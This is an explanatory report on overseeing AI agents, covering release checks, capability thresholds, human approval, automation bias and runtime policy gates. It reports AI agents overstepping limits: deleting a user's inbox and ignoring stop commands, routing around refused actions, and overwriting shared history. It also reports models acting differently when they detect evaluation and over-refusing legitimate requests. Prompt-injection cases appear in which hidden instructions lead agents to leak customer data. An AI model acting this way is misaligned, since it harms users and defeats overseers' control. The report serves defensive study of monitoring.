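OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The company publishes descriptions of its safety testing for "big new launches", and reserves organised attempts to provoke harmful behaviour for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It concluded, among other things, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

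Taken literally, this would be impractical, because a team that adjusts the support agent's instructions every day cannot write an impact assessment every day. But the team shouldn't decide which updates are small by how much work they took, since editing one sentence of the instructions can change the agent's behaviour, and replacing the database behind it may take months without changing any replies.

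A better rule relies on facts that someone else can check. Any change to the model, the instructions, the tools, the data the agent can read or the people it can write to would trigger all the automated tests. A new tool or a new group of recipients would also reopen the impact assessment. The release system can detect most of these changes by comparing the new version's files and permissions with the old ones, so the team doesn't have to declare them.

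Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company allows any update that raises the agent's error rate by no more than half a percentage point. Ten updates that each raise it by 0.4 points would all pass, leaving the agent 4 points worse than the version originally approved. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version prevents this. Testers should also examine the changes in combination, since OpenAI's changes had looked harmless one at a time.

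A gradual rollout limits the damage from problems that tests miss. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork through an early-access programme in March 2026 and made it generally available in June, which gave the team time to find problems while fewer people were exposed. OpenAI's full rollout took about a day. A company can quickly restore an earlier version of a chatbot, but doing so would not recover the invoices that the support agent's early users had lost.

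### Capability thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had to weigh the evidence when the product was already finished. Some developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier developers, have tried to settle part of the release decision in advance for the gravest risks. Their safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection before the company may release it.

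One example is Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI organisations made in May 2024. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the framework originally tracked three abilities: giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; giving significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. An update in early 2026 clarified how Microsoft also tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control.

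Unlike an ordinary impact assessment, which starts from what a product is for, these tests start from the worst that somebody could do with the model. Evaluators, including outside experts where appropriate, assess the model's capabilities in each area, and the results determine whether its risk is rated low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model first needs further review and additional safety and security measures. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it says it will pause development and deployment until better protection exists.

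The threshold therefore allows a company to release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards are adequate. For example, a model that could help an attacker write malicious software may still go on sale once filters block such requests or only approved customers have access. The release decision depends on judging both what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. A company that is confident in its assessment of the model's abilities can still release a dangerous model if it judges the safeguards carelessly.

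Both judgements are difficult. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because a more skilful user might succeed. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation and are more likely to comply with harmful requests that seem hypothetical or free of consequences. A test may therefore misjudge how well a model's safeguards will work in real use.

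The wording also leaves room for judgement. To measure "significant" help with a weapon, evaluators might give related laboratory tasks to one group of people with the model and another without it, and compare their success. They would then have to choose between using the estimate and using the upper end of the interval, like the company with its 10-point limit on selection rates. For a biological weapon, the upper end is the safer choice. Using it also means that a small or inconclusive study would trigger the stronger safeguards, so the developer would have a reason to pay for a better one.

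A threshold works as a release gate when the consequence follows automatically from the result. If a "high" rating locks the release system until people outside the product team have confirmed the safeguards, the model stays unreleased even if its managers want to launch it. If the rating only starts a discussion among those managers, they are in much the same position as OpenAI's managers were in April 2025. In either case, Microsoft decides whether it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk, and it can also amend the framework, a problem discussed below.

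## Does human approval catch harmful actions?

Release checks and capability thresholds determine whether a system may run. Once the support agent is running, it will propose actions that no tester foresaw. The most common safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent acts, as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork normally does. Several recent experiments have measured how often people refuse approval when they should.

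### Four kinds of human control

Companies use the phrase "human in the loop" for different arrangements. In the most familiar one, the agent pauses before each consequential action and a person allows or refuses it. But some coding tools let users either approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests. Users who choose the broader option may not realize they have set a standing rule.

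*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a person approves a whole plan once instead of responding to a prompt at each step. The coding agent Devin adds a second checkpoint for the finished code, which is sensible because an agent can depart from its plan. For example, a support employee might approve "find the invoices, check consent, reply" before the agent opens an attachment containing an instruction to skip the consent check.

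Reviewing a random sample afterwards takes less time, but it easily misses rare breaches. Suppose the privacy officer reads 200 of last month's messages. If 1% of all messages broke the rule, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If 0.1% broke it, the chance is about 18%.

Finally, somebody may have the power to stop the agent mid-task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A stop command sent only to the model works only if the model obeys it, so the support desk's stop button should cut off the agent's access to the mail server.

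### What a reviewer needs

Human approval does little to catch harmful actions unless the reviewer has enough information and time to judge the request, the competence to understand it, the authority to block it and the freedom to refuse without being penalized. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, sets out similar conditions and describes a case in which reviewers had formal authority but few of the other conditions were met. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Employees were responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

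Users also often lack the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't tell them what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains.

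An approval prompt can describe an action accurately without revealing its harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that the user has forbidden the transfer.

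Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen to find out what reviewers should see. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
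| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about one harmful request in four.

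One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the boundary. For an employee to have authority in practice, refusing to let the support agent email an invoice should also stop it from pasting the invoice into a web form.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

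*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask users to approve many of these commands, but in auto mode an automated check reviews them instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran in either case.

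The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the check had allowed.

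| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the software check and human approval would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the check alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught six. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the software, so a company can't assume that a human reviewer will catch what the software misses.

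### How far to trust the result

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would not have affected them. Research indicates that having a stake in the task affects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing the bias had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of it, or none. So an engineer guarding a company's production database would probably block more than 13.6%.

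Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which makes the product more attractive. The company makes the automated check, paid for the comparison, and published the result in the announcement that made the check the default. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the result depends heavily on which commands the experiment used. Commands that are "clearly dangerous" suit an automated check, whereas a person might do relatively better on a command that is dangerous only because of something a colleague said that morning. The comparison also lacks a false positive rate for the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

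Anthropic's data from real use points in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This data is harder to interpret, though, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

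Reviewers did much better in two other experiments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the plainest screen. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

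One likely reason is that participants saw so many bad requests. Half of the requests were harmful in one experiment and more than a third were out of bounds in the other, so participants soon learned to watch for problems. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions described in plain language, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, which is easier than reading a computer command. Neither 13.6% nor 59.6% applies to all reviewers and requests, so a company that relies on approval needs to know the figure for its own.

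### Do fewer, larger decisions get more attention?

Anthropic found that, in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most single actions are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users' settings suggest that many want to avoid the prompts. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

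The 39% shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they catch harm. A programmer may reject a plan because it is slow, because it misunderstands the task or because they thought of a better idea, and changing a plan is easy before work starts. To learn whether plan approval improves safety, an experimenter would have to put a dangerous step into some of the plans and count how many people object.

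Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved the routine actions and sent people only ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions among them. Overall, this group stopped 97 of 245 out-of-bounds actions, or 40%.

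Plans may hold people's attention because reviewers know how to judge whether a plan is what they wanted. The support desk could likewise group a task's steps into one decision and state the outcome: "This will send twelve months of Ms Tan's invoices to an address she has not registered."

### Deferring to the machine

In hiring, lending and medicine, people usually review a system's recommendations rather than its actions, but the problem is similar. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy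 of very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training people about AI doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and their accuracy scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other doctors' after adjustment.

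In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI models. According to HR Dive, participants who had no AI, or a neutral one, picked white and non-white candidates equally often. Those with a moderately biased model copied its preference, whichever group it favoured. Those with a severely biased model made choices that were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

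Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a hiring and lending experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some got recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and the discriminatory system still shifted their choices against women. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so reviewers like them may not refuse even when they are free to.

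Financial incentives can also make human approval less likely to catch harm. In a lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants were more likely to override an AI's recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

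Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, drew on earlier evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) to argue that governments assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without testing whether they can. If they can't, the policy makes a faulty algorithm look safe, and the agency that bought it can blame the employee who signed off. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works. His argument also applies to companies. A commitment to have a person approve every message may be weaker than it sounds, because that person may be in the same position as Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt.

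Some measures do make reviewers more critical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined the judgements of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Both results suggest that reviewers do better when they are shown which AI outputs to doubt, or are at least encouraged to doubt them in general.

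### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose the support agent proposes 6,000 actions a day and a person must approve each one. The number of reviewers needed is

actions per day × seconds per review ÷ seconds of reviewing per person per day.

If each person can review attentively for six hours a day, they have 21,600 seconds for reviews. The first three review times below are close to those in the experiments. The three-minute figure is an assumption about how long it takes to look up a customer's consent.

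| Time per review | Total reviewing per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, as in Yan's experiment | 13 hours | 3 |
| 16 seconds, with a short description | 27 hours | 5 |
| 33 seconds, with organised evidence | 55 hours | 10 |
| 3 minutes, with a look at the consent record | 300 hours | 50 |

A company that bought the agent to save labour is unlikely to hire 50 people to watch it. If it assigns two, they will have about seven seconds per action and will approve nearly everything, whatever the policy requires. Assigning ten gives them 33 seconds per action but doesn't solve the problem of attention. Each reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt in less than half an hour, and by that point Anthropic's testers were blocking only about one dangerous command in twenty.

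Changing which actions need approval helps much more. If the software that enforces the consent rule cleared all but 2% of the actions, 120 a day would remain, and one person could spend three minutes on each. This works only if the software sorts correctly, because the reviewer never sees a harmful message that it clears.

### Where a person still adds protection

Human approval is most useful when requests are few, a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the right answer depends on information the software doesn't have. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the automated monitor lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

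In lending, for example, the Berlin research institute HIIG describes credit analysts who review unclear applications and can correct for facts the algorithm overlooks, such as a temporary drop in income during parental leave. But a model's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to hand the decision to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that when a model is unsure, a lender who overrides its favourable prediction can leave members of a protected group worse off than the model alone would have. Some people improve on the model in these cases, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance. Reviewers need a way to get facts the model lacks, such as a phone number for the customer.

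Who approves also matters. A programmer who approves Claude Code's commands is usually the person who wants the task finished, and a support employee rewarded for fast replies has a similar incentive. The decision should go to someone outside the team, such as the privacy officer.

The company can test whether that officer still reads the requests by occasionally adding fake forbidden requests to the queue, much as Anthropic did, and counting how many the officer approves. These tests also give the officer a reason to stay alert when real breaches are rare.

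A person has to decide on the widower's request for his late wife's invoices, because no consent register will settle it. The privacy officer can phone him and ask for proof that he is handling the estate. If the officer is on holiday and has no deputy, the message should wait, because an approval step that lets requests through after a day without an answer only delays them.

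## How do technical gates block an action before it happens?

The company needs a runtime gate to hold the widower's message for the privacy officer. The gate can stop an action before it takes effect, and it can check all 6,000 of the support agent's daily actions, which would take more reviewers than the company could afford.

Companies also restrict agents in other ways while they run, but some of these cannot block an action. The table compares five mechanisms, using as an example the promise not to send customer data outside the company without consent.

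| Mechanism | How it works | What it guarantees | How a stranger could still get customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The company tells the model what not to do | Nothing, though breaches become less likely | The stranger's message misleads the model |
| Access permissions | Other systems refuse the agent certain tools or data | The agent's account cannot use what they refuse | The agent needs both the records and the email tool for its job |
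| Content filter | Software searches text for forbidden material | Text that matches a listed pattern does not pass | The reply describes an invoice in other words |
| Rules in a policy engine | Software compares the action and its circumstances with written rules | The same facts always lead to the same decision | The consent register is out of date |
| Model that judges each action | A second model reads the action and decides | No fixed guarantee, only an error rate that the company can measure | The model mistakes a vague remark for consent |

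An instruction is a weak control because the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else. Microsoft points out that this stream also contains users' messages, retrieved documents and possibly text from an attacker. If the model follows a stranger's email instead of the company's rule, the instruction alone can't block the resulting action.

Permissions are much firmer, since they hold even when a stranger has deceived the agent. But a permission normally doesn't depend on what the agent has done before. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) observe in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that access control therefore cannot distinguish harmless uses of database and email permissions from using them to leak data. The support desk can't remove either permission without losing most of the agent's usefulness.

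A company can change an agent's permissions during a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes controls that would let an agent keep reading data but stop it from changing any. This lets the company limit the damage without abandoning the task, if a person or system detects the risk in time.

### A check that the agent can skip

A good rule is of little use if the agent decides whether to apply it. Suppose the support team builds a tool called "check consent" and instructs the agent to use it before every email. Even if the tool always reads the register correctly, it protects people only when the agent follows that instruction. An agent that a stranger has misled, or that skips a step in a long task, can still send the invoices without using the tool.

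Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance. Under enforced compliance, the gate stands between the agent and its tools, so the agent can't act without a check. The support team could arrange this by giving the mail account's password to the gate instead of the agent. The agent would submit its draft to the gate, and the mail server would accept messages only from the gate. If the agent skipped the check, no email would go out.

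Checks inside the agent's own program may run every time, but the team that wants the task finished also controls them, and a security group cannot update or inspect them separately. An agent that can write and run code might also change or avoid them. For these reasons, Kaptein and colleagues regard such checks as useful self-regulation but want the gate to run outside the agent.

Even a gate that the agent cannot skip covers only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tested this with several commercial and open-source controls, including Microsoft's, and found that actions that did not pass through a control took effect unchecked. A company therefore needs a complete list of the ways its agent can affect other systems, so that it can send each one through a gate or remove it.

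### Rules about a sequence of actions

Many breaches, such as sending raw invoice rows to the auditor, consist of steps that look harmless on their own. A rule that evaluates each action separately must either allow these breaches or block ordinary work.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. They write a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

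The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- P is the execution path, the ordered series of steps the agent has taken so far, with the input and output of each.
- s is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning relevant facts that this agent's path does not contain, such as what other agents have read.

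The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy, from zero (certain compliance) to one (certain violation). It must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise an auditor could not reproduce a decision later, and the company could not state what the rule guarantees.

An access permission is a simpler policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and ignores the path. A prompt instruction is not a policy in this sense, because it makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them.

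For the support desk, Σ would include the consent register. The rule gives these results when the stranger has no entry there:

| Steps so far | Proposed action | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has read the stranger's message | Read the customer's record | 0 | Allow |
| Agent has read the stranger's message | Email the stranger to ask for the customer's name | 0 | Allow |
| Agent has also read the customer's record | Email a colleague in billing | 0 | Allow |
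| Agent has also read the customer's record | Email the stranger | 1 | Hold for approval |

The agent may read a record, and it may send an email. But once it has read the record, it may no longer email an outsider without consent or approval. In pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
breach(agent, path, action, company):
    if action is not an email: return 0
    if path contains the officer's approval of this email: return 0
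    for each recipient outside the company:
        for each account record read earlier in path:
            if company.consents has no valid entry for (record, recipient):
                return 1
    return 0

if breach(...) = 1: hold the email for the privacy officer
otherwise:          carry out the action
```

The rule checks every recipient, so it catches the copied-in stranger the ethics officer found before the launch. It does not use the agent's identity, because the pledge applies to every agent. If the officer approves the email, the approval becomes a new step in the path. The gate then runs the rule again, gets zero and sends the message.

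This rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email says, so it would hold even the message about the bill that doubled in March. It would also hold a reply about opening hours if the agent had opened a record first. The support desk can avoid some of these false alarms by letting the agent open a record only when a question requires it.

The gate can keep a short summary of the path, such as a list of the records the agent has read and the approvals it has received, and update it after every step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path before each action. The summary also has to track data passed between agents. If the support agent passes an invoice to a second agent that writes the emails, the second agent's own path contains no account record. The gate can stop the email only if the summary includes the transfer.

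Some policies give an action a score between zero and one. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, the company labels its data by sensitivity, and the score for sending anything outside the company rises with the highest sensitivity level the agent has read. If the scale goes up to five and the agent has read something at level four, the score is 0.8. The company sets the thresholds that determine whether the gate allows the action, pauses it for a person to review, or ends the task.

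When several policies apply, the proposed combined score is one minus the product of (1 − π) across the policies, where π is each policy's score. Ten policies that each give 0.05 produce 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an action could thus be blocked even though no single policy gives it a high score. The combined score equals the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. Two rules that detect the same problem, each with a score of 0.5, would give 0.75 although the chance of a violation is still 0.5.

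The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine. Even that engine treats the scores as severity ratings, because the data needed to turn them into probabilities does not yet exist. The lack of data matters less for the support desk, whose rule returns only zero or one. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to be yes-or-no rules like this one.

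### Policy engines and their results

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, released in June 2026, is a standard way of connecting such rules to an agent. A configuration file sets which rules apply at each of eight points: when the agent starts and stops, when it receives a request, before and after each call to the model, before and after each use of a tool, and before the final answer. At each point the rules can allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it to a person. In Microsoft's example, a rule that runs before the email tool denies any message to an outside address.

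The specification lets a large company's security team write the rule once and apply it to agents that different teams have built with different software, so each team doesn't have to rebuild the rule in its own code. But the program that runs the agent has to supply the agent's history at every check. If the support team's program leaves out the fact that the agent has read a record, a rule that depends on that step will not work.

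Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) describes testing the specification on a demonstration agent for a bank. The bank required proof of authorisation before the agent read or changed the data of sensitive customers, such as VIPs. The agent had a correct and well-tested gate for deposit accounts. The loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later, and nobody had connected them to the gate.

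The agent broke the requirement on 8% of 72 test prompts. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%, and a rule in the policy engine reduced it to zero without blocking legitimate requests. The rule used the customer's risk category, which every service reported, so it could also cover services added later. With so few test prompts, a true violation rate of about 4% could still produce zero violations by chance, but the comparison supports the argument that a rule can prevent violations that an instruction cannot.

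A second test covered requests from people who used pressure or claimed authority they had not proved. No field in the data separated these requests from honest ones, so Microsoft could not write a fixed rule and used a model to judge them instead. On 120 new requests, the judging model and a stricter prompt each eliminated the breaches. But with the stricter prompt, the agent failed 47% of legitimate requests, typically by refusing them. With the judging model, it failed 27%, the same as before the change. Microsoft's own software generated the cases for both tests, and the company presents them as a demonstration, so the percentages may not apply to real banks.

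Blocking too much was also the main problem in a test of VeriWeave, a policy engine from the University of Klagenfurt. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes how the engine allows an action, sends it to review or denies it. If several rules match, a denial overrides a review and a review overrides an allowance, regardless of the order of the rules. An action that matches no rule goes to review. The engine also requires particular kinds of evidence for some actions. For example, a software update needs an approved change ticket, which other documents cannot replace, however many there are.

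On 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave decided 98.9% correctly and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The correct answers came from the same kind of rules that the engine applies, so the result mostly shows that the software does what its designers intended. Removing only the evidence requirement caused the engine to wrongly allow 29% of all cases, and removing only the review of unknown actions caused it to wrongly allow 13%.

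A smaller test is more informative about everyday use. Two people independently judged 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one, marking 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave again allowed nothing that it should have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5%) to a person for review. If the support desk's gate sent on as many, the privacy officer would soon have the same unmanageable queue as a reviewer who has to approve everything.

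The choice of engine did not cause the errors. OPA and Cedar, two established policy engines, had the same accuracy when they ran equivalent rules, and also erred only by sending acceptable actions to review. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four mistakes and did not wrongly allow any action. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared a rule engine, a simpler program and a language model on 20 small scenarios, and all three decided every case correctly when they had complete facts and rules. Its researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, so the test was easy. Still, both studies suggest that the content of a company's rules matters more than which engine it buys.

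### Rules written for a single task

The support agent has a narrow job, so people can write its rules in advance, but a personal assistant may have to pay a bill in one task and summarise an inbox in the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model's input is the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It normally writes the policy before the agent reads any outside material, so a hostile web page cannot influence the policy.

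Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and a misled agent could then pay any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy can require the agent to read the transaction history first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and an amount in that history.

Tiffany and colleagues tested this by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy would permit any series of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On 949 combinations of a short task and an attack, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks, depending on the model, while lists of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. The difference was larger in 212 attacks on longer tasks, where the attacker misused tools that the task needed. Sapien's policies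 ruled out 65% of those attacks, and the lists ruled out 32%.

The agents remained useful, completing one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than agents without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. For example, a policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel was in the database as "London Luxury".

More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien did not stop depended on the meaning of a text. A policy can ensure that a summary goes only to Alice, but ordinary code cannot check whether the summary is honest. Sapien can ask a second model to check, but the researchers assumed in their test that an attacker would fool that model too.

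As with a model that judges single messages, a generated policy should only add restrictions to the company's fixed rules and never relax them.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

An agent in a coding tool can run too many different commands for anyone to write a rule for each, so Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge commands. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, this automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how an earlier version worked and how often it erred.

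Some actions skip the judging model, such as reading, searching, and changing files inside the user's project, where the user can normally inspect and undo the changes. Most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to the model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot affect the model's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the model directly.

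The model judges each action in up to two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead at once. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. This saves time because most actions need only the quick answer.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

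| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through | Artificial leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

To see what these rates mean in use, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 forbidden ones. The complete system would block

- 10 × (1 − 0.17) = 8.3, or about 8 of the forbidden actions, and
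- 10,000 × 0.004 = 40 of the harmless ones.

About two forbidden actions would go through. Of the 48 blocked actions, 40 would be harmless, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. This share is high despite the very low false positive rate because harmless actions are so much more common than forbidden ones. The first stage alone would stop about nine of the forbidden actions but also 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids 810 false alarms and lets roughly one more forbidden action through.

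The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A judging model at the support desk could make the same mistake. If a customer once wrote "my accountant will be in touch", the model might take that as consent to send a year of invoices to whoever claims to be the accountant. A rule that requires an entry in the register prevents this error because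 it does not depend on interpreting the customer's words.

By August 2026, customers were combining auto mode with other controls. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, describes three such customers. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. The software company Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions, and one of its engineers still approves each step when working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people, which is close to what the support desk needs.

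Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained at least one denial. False positives alone could produce that rate, because at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a denial. Vorwerck presents the 10% figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but to show that it is useful, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

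### What a gate costs

A check delays every action, though fixed rules take very little time. VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds per request, including recording the decision, in a test with four requests at once. Sapien's fixed checks took less than a millisecond, plus up to 45 milliseconds to pass the action through the gate. In the comparison on 150 scenarios, the language model took 1.34 seconds per decision, which someone waiting for an email from the support desk would not notice.

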